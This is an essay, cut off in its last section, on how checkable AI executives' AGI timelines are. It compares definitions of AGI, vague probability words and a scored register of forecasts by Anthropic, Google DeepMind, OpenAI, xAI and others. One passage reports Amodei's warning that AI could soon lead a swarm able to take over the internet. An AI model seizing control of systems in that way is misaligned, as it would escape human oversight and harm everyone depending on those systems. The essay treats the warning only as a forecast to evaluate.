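# How far AI companies can be held to account for their AGI timelines

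## What an AGI timeline says and what makes it checkable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a statement about when such AI, or some capability on the way to it, will exist. Executives at the companies that train the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, give timelines in interviews, essays and conference talks, and governments and investors act on them. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) name promises of AGI as one motive behind Stargate, the AI infrastructure project that Donald Trump presented in January 2025, and behind a House of Representatives vote to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years. They also argue that the vagueness of the term helps executives avoid accountability. That is a fair description of much talk about AGI,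 but a speaker can word a prediction so that outsiders can check it.

### Competing definitions

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. He meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that this definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. The large developers have since answered those questions differently.

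OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Decoder reported that, in a contract, OpenAI and Microsoft added a condition of roughly $100 billion in returns for early investors. Economic value is a possible measure of AGI, but Morris and colleagues argue that a system might be able to do most jobs years before legal and social obstacles fall away and employers use it. The charter's wording allows one to date AGI from either moment.

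Morris and her co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled human over a wide range of non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of those tasks, "Expert" AGI the 90th and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th. The highest level is superintelligence, which outperforms everyone. They also classify other people's definitions by level. They place the definition of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, at "Emerging", Legg's at "Competent" and OpenAI's at "Exceptional".

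Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has the most demanding definition of them all short of superintelligence. An AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", he told Kantrowitz (2026) for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. It would have to produce a theory like general relativity or found a new genre of art, and match human athletes in controlling a body. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His definition, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, starts with a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing.

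| Definition | How good | At what | Physical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Better than humans | Most economically valuable work | Unclear |
| "Competent AGI", Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult or better | Most cognitive tasks | No |
| AGI, Hassabis in Kantrowitz | The greatest scientists and artists | All cognitive capabilities | Yes |
| "Powerful AI", Amodei | Above a Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | No |

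The choice of definition can move an AGI date by years. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Hassabis, who works in the same corporate group, said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. They could agree on the result of every test ever run on an AI system and still date AGI more than a decade apart. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has declared AGI achieved, but under a definition that an AI agent meets by building one briefly viral app worth a billion dollars.

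Definitions of AGI also differ within a single company. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for median human level on most cognitive tasks, a far lower bar than the one the company's chief executive sets. The median also depends on which people are counted. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, whereas Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. On a programming task, the first approach would compare the system with programmers, and the second would compare it mostly with people who cannot program.

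### Forecasts, targets, promises and claims about the present

Executives also use dates in different ways once they have chosen a definition. Sometimes they forecast, meaning they state what they expect. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026). If 2030 passes without AGI, he will not have broken a promise, and he may not have judged badly. One can judge a forecaster by whether the things he calls 50% likely happen about half the time.

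A target is a capability that a company is working to reach by a certain date, whether or not it expects to succeed. A team may aim for March because a tight deadline concentrates effort, while privately believing it has a one-in-three chance of finishing by then. If the team misses that deadline, it doesn't show that anyone misjudged the odds.

A company's promise to act can depend on a forecast about AGI. OpenAI's charter promises that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it doesn't say who should estimate that chance. If a rival announced that it had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could answer that it puts the chance at 40%, or that the rival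 means something else by AGI. An outsider couldn't then show that the condition for OpenAI's promise had been met.

Finally, some claims are about the present, such as OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that "the AGI era" is here (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). People can already test the system, so the dispute is over what would count as AGI.

A speaker who doesn't distinguish between these can more easily back away from a claim later. For example, a company can call a date a target after it has passed, even if it sounded like a forecast while the company was raising money. Percentages can be confusing in the same way. R&D World quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI. He was estimating how far OpenAI had already come, but a listener could easily think he meant a 70 to 80% chance of reaching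 AGI.

### The five parts of a checkable statement

A statement must specify a capability, a date, a probability or level of commitment, a test and a judge before outsiders can tell whether it came true.

A timeline should name a capability narrower than "AGI" wherever possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends dropping the term for policy purposes because AI systems improve unevenly and there will be no clear point at which they become AGI. It argues that a system could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. It proposes watching specific abilities instead, such as expert-level virology or fully autonomous AI research.

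An AGI timeline should give a calendar date. A forecast of "five to ten years away" can be checked only if someone records when it was made, and if the speaker repeats it each year, the deadline keeps moving back.

The third part depends on the kind of statement. A forecast needs a probability. One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 70%, but a series of such forecasts can be scored, for example with the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. For a target or a promise, the company needs to state how firmly it is committed, including what it will do or forfeit if it misses the date.

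Morris and colleagues decline to propose a benchmark for their levels of AGI, and they hesitate to say what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a given level. Burnell and colleagues do propose a way to test systems. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and would measure each with several kinds of task that the developer has never seen. A sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. A single average would hide the difference between a system that beats the median on all ten faculties and one that reaches the 99th percentile on nine but fails badly on the tenth.

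They also want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Without one, the company would judge its own work when it has the most to gain from passing.

Decision analysts use the clairvoyance test, which goes back to Ronald Howard at Stanford, to find gaps in a question. A question passes if someone who knows every fact about the future, but cannot read your mind, could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will more than a millimetre of rain fall at the Heathrow weather station on 1 March 2030?" passes, but "Will OpenAI have built AGI by 2030?" fails, even if the clairvoyant has OpenAI's charter. She would have to ask whether "most" work means most occupations or most hours, and whether the system must be doing the work or merely be able to. Waiting until 2030 will not settle the question either, because she already knows everything there is to know about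 2030 and still cannot answer it.

### Why "could" and "a few years" resist checking

Intelligence agencies had trouble with vague odds long before AI companies did. A US National Intelligence Estimate from March 1951 described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so some of them thought an attack was likely and others thought it was unlikely.

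Kent proposed tying a few words to ranges of numbers. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" about 75%, give or take 12. He wanted to reserve "possible" for cases where nobody could estimate the odds, and to forbid adjectives in front of it. The scheme never became official. Some colleagues laughed at it, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent also suspected that writers facing a hard estimate preferred phrases that seemed definite but freed them of responsibility.

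A follow-up survey found much more agreement about the meaning of some probability words than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds 41 expressions conveyed. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. For "probably", 90% of analysts gave odds close to 75%. Agreement was only 60% for "could", 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility", the phrase used in the Yugoslav estimate about thirteen years earlier. The policy officers, who regularly read such estimates, also tended to assign lower odds than the analysts did. The survey was informal and covered only professionals, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight, but a general audience hearing an executive on a podcast is unlikely to agree more closely.

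Wark also asked what "next few years" means, and 19% of respondents chose two to three years, 30% chose two to four and 34% chose two to five. Some listeners would therefore take a December 2026 prediction of AGI in the "next few years" to mean by the end of 2029, and others by the end of 2031.

Besides meaning different things to different people, "could" allows for both outcomes, so the claim that AGI could arrive by 2030 would still be true if AGI didn't arrive by then. Kent noticed that "the Soviets could develop such a radar" may express odds, or may only mean that they have the ability. "We could build AGI by 2028" has the same two readings, and if it only means that the speakers have the ability, it is hardly a timeline. "Plausible" is weaker still. It means only that the story is coherent and not absurd, which is also true of many stories that never happen.

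### A vague sentence and its repair

An invented example is "We could plausibly have AGI within the next few years." The speaker doesn't say whose definition of AGI applies, and "the next few years" could mean anything from two to five. "Could plausibly" gives no probability, and the sentence may be a forecast or a hopeful description of the company's plans. The speaker also names no test for AGI and no one to judge whether it has been met. As a result, nothing that happens by 2031 would oblige the speaker to admit a mistake.

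The same forecast with the missing details filled in might read: "We see a 60% chance that by 31 December 2029 a system we sell will beat the human median on all ten of Google DeepMind's cognitive faculties, on unseen tasks that an outside laboratory, which we name today, will set, run and publish." The clairvoyant would still have some questions about this version, but far fewer. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they concede that the score then depends partly on the software around the model, so the company would have to say which tools it allows. They also found large gaps in the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Someone would have to build the missing tests and set the pass mark before the forecast could be of much use.

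The repair also has a drawback. A system could meet every condition in the new sentence without founding a new genre of art, and Hassabis would still deny that it was AGI. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, described the general problem in a class that Edge (2015) published. He said that only small questions can be settled rigorously, though people care about big ones. He proposed asking clusters of small questions whose answers together bear on the big one. A company that did this would publish a dozen dated forecasts about particular abilities, each with its own number, instead of one date for AGI.

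## What the leading companies have said about capabilities and dates

Most heads of large AI developers have given a date for AGI or something close to it, and as of December 2026 most of those dates are still in the future. Nearly all of them did so in interviews or at conferences. Anthropic also gave a date in a written submission to the US government, so its claims are the easiest to examine in detail.

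### Anthropic

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025). The company defined "powerful AI" as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface open to a person doing digital work. Such a system can also reason through complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when needed. It can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Anthropic anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

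"As soon as" sets an earliest date but no latest one, so the sentence will still be true if powerful AI arrives in 2035. But in the introduction to the same submission, Anthropic wrote without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before 20 January 2029. In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

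These statements fail under different conditions. If everyone agreed in July 2027 that powerful AI didn't exist, the forecast on the website would be wrong, but the "as soon as" sentence would not be, and the sentence about the administration could still come true in the following eighteen months. A company spokesman would answer critics of the website forecast by quoting the submission.

Anthropic presented the date on its website as an expectation and credited it to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. Amodei described it as a possibility. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that powerful AI, as he had said in the earlier one, "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out. He saw "a strong chance it could be very soon" but cautioned that nothing in the new essay was "intended to communicate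 certainty or even likelihood". He had been blunter at Davos in January 2025, where, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things".

The predicted capability also varies. The definition in Amodei's essay has six properties, including that the developer can run millions of copies of the system at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Anthropic left that property out of the version it submitted to the White House. A slow and expensive system that reasoned like a Nobel laureate could meet the definition in the submission but not the one in the essay.

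Anthropic was much more exact about electricity elsewhere in the submission. It projected that by 2027 training a single frontier model would need computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, and it asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by the same year. Its case for urgent government action also rested on its forecast of an intellect at the level of a Nobel laureate, but it offered no measure of that intellect comparable to a cluster's power draw.

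Amodei gave a shorter timeline in September 2026, in an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (Associated Press, 2026) reports his warning that within six to 12 months AI could be capable of leading a swarm that could take over the entire internet. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) quotes a vaguer version, in which he expects capabilities over the same period to be "quite scary". The swarm is a specific danger with a date, September 2027 at the latest, but it would still be hard to judge whether the prediction came true, because he said "could", he was asking the industry to prevent it, and no one can safely run a full test of whether an AI system can seize the internet.

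His co-founder Jack Clark made several dated predictions in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026. AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year* lists them: AI working with humans will make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, companies run solely by AI will earn millions of dollars within 18 months, two-legged robots will help tradespeople within two years, and AI systems will be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. The prediction about companies is the easiest to check, since an auditor can count revenue and staff. The Nobel prediction may not get an official verdict for years. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein shape prediction in 2020, and its makers won the prize in 2024, which was quick by Nobel standards.

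Reports of Clark's lecture also differ on how firmly he made his predictions. AInauten reports them without qualification, while Antena 3's Romanian report, *Inteligența artificială se apropie de un punct SF*, says that AI "could" contribute to a major discovery and that such companies "could" appear. Anyone who wants to score the predictions in 2027 will need a recording of the lecture to check his wording.

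Anthropic's most detailed figures about the future come from an August 2026 poll of its employees, which 1,334 answered. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports the weaker claim that AI will be *able* to make one.

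The 91% is the share of respondents who agreed, not a probability. If every employee put the chance at 55%, all of them might agree and the figure would be 100%. The figure also leaves open what counts as Nobel-level. Answers about a nearer milestone in the same survey show how much the definition can matter. According to TecnoAndroid, nine in ten of the staff expect AI to carry out a research study by itself by 2027, compared with 38% of the public, but about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, conduct and publish a study as a qualified professional would. If Anthropic's own employees can't agree on whether AI has already passed this milestone, reaching 2027 won't settle whether it has.

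The economic forecasts by Anthropic's staff are much easier to check. ITHome's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that most of the staff surveyed expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, up from 4.2% now. Their answers also imply median economic growth of 17.1% that year, compared with 2.2% last year. The US government publishes both figures, so outsiders will be able to check these forecasts, but only Anthropic could confirm another median answer, that AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030.

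Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, defends the survey by arguing that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in adopting AI, so its staff may notice early what others will see later. TecnoAndroid objects that if better access to the models explained the gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do today, but they mostly agree on that and disagree about how fast it will improve. The employees also have an interest in the answer, since the value of AI companies depends largely on what people expect of future AI. Their answers are individual views and don't bind the company.

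### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has given its best-known dates. He ran the laboratory until the second half of 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying AGI was "like 5 to 10 years away", and he repeated the range at Davos the following month. By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a profile first published in WSJ Magazine.

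| When and where Hassabis spoke | His estimate | In calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, Axios summit | 5 to 10 years | December 2030 to December 2035 |
| January 2026, Davos | 5 to 10 years | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| May 2026, after Google's developer conference | Four years or sooner | By May 2030 |
| Mid-2026, Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026, WSJ Magazine | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

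The middle of his range moved from the summer of 2033 to the spring of 2029 in less than a year. The January and October ranges don't overlap, so if AGI by his definition arrives in 2029, it will fit only the October range. His January statements are also hard to reconcile with each other. That month he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, but his five-to-ten-year range doesn't begin until 2031. If he meant the range to hold most of the probability, the chance of AGI arriving before 2031 must be below 50%.

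The WSJ Magazine profile gives Demis Hassabis's earlier estimate in 2026 as three to five years and omits the longer range, so its readers would not learn how far his estimate had moved. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) notes that other outlets cite different earlier figures.

In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, compared the transcripts of Hassabis's remarks at Davos and Stanford. Marcus sided with the Davos remarks, accepting the demanding definition of AGI that Hassabis gave there and predicting that AGI in that sense would not arrive this decade. Hassabis had said in January that current systems were "nowhere near" it.

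Changing a forecast after a year of rapid progress is reasonable, and never changing it would be more suspicious, but it is fair to ask for the reason. The reason DeepMind's CEO gave was rather general. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes his shorter estimate to growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path, and reports that he describes current AI agents as a "practice run" for AGI. This doesn't show which of the abilities in his definition had come closer. In April he had named several problems that researchers still needed to solve, including learning continuously from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). If he published his view of each of those problems alongside every new date, others could check whether the date followed from those views.

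Tom's Guide also reports that Hassabis admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may have meant phrases such as "the foothills of the singularity" and not the dates, but a near date strengthens the case for a policy he is promoting. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he published a personal manifesto calling for a US-led body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Listeners cannot tell how much of his date is forecast and how much is encouragement to prepare.

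Hassabis has come closer than most executives to proposing a test. In what he calls the Einstein Test, developers would train a system only on knowledge from before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it could make the discovery itself. Free Press Journal gives 1911 as the cut-off and general relativity, from 1915, as the discovery. Exame gives 1901 as the cut-off and Einstein's work of 1905 as the goal. The choice matters because a system might manage one without the other. Someone would also have to keep later physics out of the training data, decide how many attempts and hints to allow, and judge whether a partly correct theory passes. But these are ordinary problems of experimental design, and solving them would define the achievement that Hassabis's date is meant to predict.

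*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, plots how fifteen people and groups have changed their estimates of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Each has published at least two forecasts with ranges. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though several, including Amodei and the contributors to the forecasting site Metaculus, pushed them back during 2025. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

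Amodei and Hassabis are the only heads of frontier developers on the chart. FutureSearch explains that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. The comparison is rough because, as FutureSearch concedes, some of the fifteen fit the shared definition only loosely. Hassabis is a clear example, since his definition of AGI also requires it to rival human athletes.

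FutureSearch also cites a rule of probability that applies to Hassabis's remark in October that "I'm updating nearer and nearer". A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so she should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance today but expects to say 70% next year, she already expects to see evidence for 70% and should raise her number now. A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule, because surprising news can come several times in a row. But a forecaster who notices such a run in his own record has reason to ask whether his current date is still too late.

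### OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Meta

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg in early 2025 that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo. Listeners tend to interpret "probably" in similar ways, so the main uncertainty is what would count as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI, but Altman did not tie his forecast to that definition. In September 2026 he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a personal blog.

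Altman said at a summit in India in February 2026 that AI could reach superintelligence within two years. NDTV treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing and concluded that he expects AGI as early as 2028. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, so anyone who expects it by February 2028 should expect AGI sooner.

*OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year. The report is secondhand, and the 80% figure resembles Greg Brockman's remark that he was "70 to 80% there". Even if the report is accurate, outsiders couldn't test an internal system. OpenAI has made more specific commitments about automating its own research, with targets in 2026 and 2028.

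Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given the nearest date for AGI. At Davos in January 2026 he predicted it "by year-end", provided that xAI's computing infrastructure grew as planned, according to TechBullion (2026). If the year ends without AGI, he can say that the computers arrived late. In 2024 he had defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human and expected it within two years. Late that year he also said that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. His certainty would make a failure easy to score, but nobody has a way to add up the intelligence of eight billion people, so the forecast may never be tested.

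Musk has also made a far more modest forecast. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that on 10 November he predicted xAI's next model, Grok 5, would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, or by about 10 February 2027. Opus 5.5 already exists, and testers can give both models the same tasks. Musk did not name a benchmark, however, which leaves him more room to dispute the result.

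Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months, TechBullion reports. That means by August 2027 at the latest. A few months earlier he had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", according to Gizmodo. The two views are compatible, since a system can equal the average accountant without outperforming everyone alive. His wording is narrower than "AGI", but he would still have to say how to count tasks and whether the human is a typical professional or a leading one.

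Mark Zuckerberg has been vaguer about Meta's goal, saying only that superintelligence is "in sight", according to Gizmodo, though Meta has set up a division to build it and is spending billions of dollars. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was hardly more specific when he told an interviewer in May 2026 that he saw wide consensus that AGI would come "sooner rather than later".

### Claims that AGI is already here

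Some executives have stopped predicting AGI and started to describe it as already achieved. At the end of 2025 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Altman about the apparent gap between his claim that AGI hadn't arrived and his descriptions of what OpenAI's models could do. Kantrowitz later recounted the answer to Hassabis, in a conversation that Marcus transcribes. He said Altman had called AGI underdefined and wished everyone could agree that "we've sort of whooshed by" it on the way to superintelligence. Hassabis replied, "I'm sure he does wish that", and objected to turning AGI into a marketing term.

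OpenAI went further when it launched its flagship model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

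Brockman was no more definite about which model had reached AGI. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes a post in which he dated the AGI era to "this model, the last one, or the next one", leaving readers to choose. At the launch, he also imagined people looking back in a couple of years and deciding that AGI had appeared at "about this time". That turns a claim about the present back into a forecast, but one about what people will think.

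Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and in the same post credited more than 100,000 Nvidia systems, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus complained to Business Today that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He judged that Astra met one or two of the ten points in his own definition of AGI. Marcus both wrote that definition and applied it, so neither man has to accept the other's verdict.

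Testing Astra did not end the dispute. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and took about half as many actions as human solvers on average. But that score relied on special software around the model, and with the benchmark's neutral software Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone claiming that AGI is here would first have to settle whether the surrounding software counts as part of the system, because that determines which score describes Astra.

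Even the higher score wouldn't have settled whether AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, stressed that a perfect result is not proof of AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules lack the open-ended complexity of the real world. Brockman and Huang had not said in advance which results would demonstrate AGI, so no result could show that it hadn't arrived.

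Claims that AGI is already here are in one respect harder to check than forecasts, because they have no deadline. Journalists can ask Musk about his forecast once 2026 ends. But the models keep improving, so if a claim that AGI had arrived was premature in September 2026, it will look better each year. Critics would have to show that it was false when it was made, using a definition that the speaker never accepted.

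### The register of open statements

A checkable statement has five parts: a capability, a date, a level of commitment, a test and a judge. The table below shows how many of these each speaker supplied. A capability counts if the speaker defined it or chose something narrower than AGI. A date counts only if it is the latest date by which the capability is supposed to arrive. The word "could" does not count as a level of commitment.

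| Speaker and time | Capability | Latest date | Commitment | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark (Anthropic), May 2026 | Companies run solely by AI earn millions of dollars | November 2027 | Flat prediction | 4 |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI, four properties | 20 January 2029 | "Will" | 3 |
| Anthropic's web summary, 2025 | Powerful AI, four properties | Early 2027 | "Expect" | 3 |
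| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), October 2026 | AGI with every human cognitive ability | October 2029 | Expects | 3 |
| Suleyman (Microsoft), February 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | August 2027 | Flat prediction | 3 |
| Musk (xAI), November 2026 | Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 | February 2027 | Flat prediction | 3 |
| Altman (OpenAI), early 2025 | AGI, undefined | 20 January 2029 | "Probably" | 2 |
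| Musk, late 2024 | AI above all humans combined | 2030 | "100%" | 2 |
| Amodei (Anthropic), September 2026 | Swarm able to take over the internet | September 2027 | "Could" | 2 |
| Anthropic to the White House, March 2025 | Powerful AI, four properties | None, only an earliest date | "Could" | 1 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI, six properties | None, only an earliest date | "Could" | 1 |
| Altman, February 2026 | Superintelligence, undefined | February 2028 | "Could" | 1 |
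| Musk, January 2026 | AGI | 31 December 2026 | Depends on xAI's infrastructure | 1 |
| Zuckerberg (Meta), 2025 | Superintelligence, undefined | None | "In sight" | 0 |

The scores are rough, and a different marker might change several by a point. Nobody on the list named a judge, and only Clark's prediction includes a test, because it mentions revenue. But a company with no staff could earn a few million dollars without any AI system being close to AGI, so a correct prediction would be little evidence for his larger one, that AI will be able to design its successors by the end of 2028.

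No row contains a probability between 0 and 100%, although Hassabis offered one in January. Outside forecasters routinely give such probabilities. In early 2026, Metaculus contributors gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion. Gizmodo reports that a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by the end of the decade, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Either group may turn out to be badly wrong, but readers will be able to use these probabilities to measure by how much.

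Of the statements in the table, only Anthropic's statements to the White House and on its own website give a capability and a date in an official document. The dates for Google DeepMind, OpenAI's AGI, xAI and Microsoft come from executives' remarks in interviews and at public events. A company can more easily call such remarks personal opinion. Hassabis also no longer runs Google DeepMind, though people take his timeline to be the laboratory's. Meta's entry has no date.

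Anthropic has since become less specific. On its *Policy* page, as of August 2026, the company expected powerful AI "in the next few years" but gave no year. It said the systems would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many fields", whereas in its March 2025 submission it had said they would match or exceed such people in most disciplines.

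## OpenAI's automated research intern, from target to declared success

OpenAI has been more specific about one of its research goals than about AGI itself. In October 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and when September came it declared that it had one. Readers can therefore compare what the company announced with what it later counted as success.

### The announcement

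OpenAI (2025) presented the target on 28 October 2025 in a livestream, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a great deal of computing power. By March 2028 it was aiming for a "fully automated AI researcher" that could carry out larger projects by itself. He said OpenAI organised its work around these dates, but that they might be quite wrong.

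Sam Altman hedged even more. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also reminded viewers, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In a post after the livestream, he wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and that OpenAI might totally fail. He said he was disclosing the goals in the public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

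Altman and Pachocki had described a target with specific dates, not a forecast, and neither gave odds of hitting it. The Information called the announcement a "very specific prediction" and asked how realistic it was.

Altman and Pachocki also didn't define the intern. Pachocki came close when he proposed measuring progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can do. He estimated about five hours for the models of the day, based on their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, but he didn't say how many hours an intern would have to reach. When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Altman answered that the term was "hugely overloaded" and that he thought it was more useful to aim for a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". He was right that an automated researcher is easier to define than AGI, but he didn't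 define it then.

### How the definitions changed

Pachocki gave a usable definition of the intern in March 2026, six months before the deadline. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), he described it as a system to which users can delegate tasks that would take a person "a few days".

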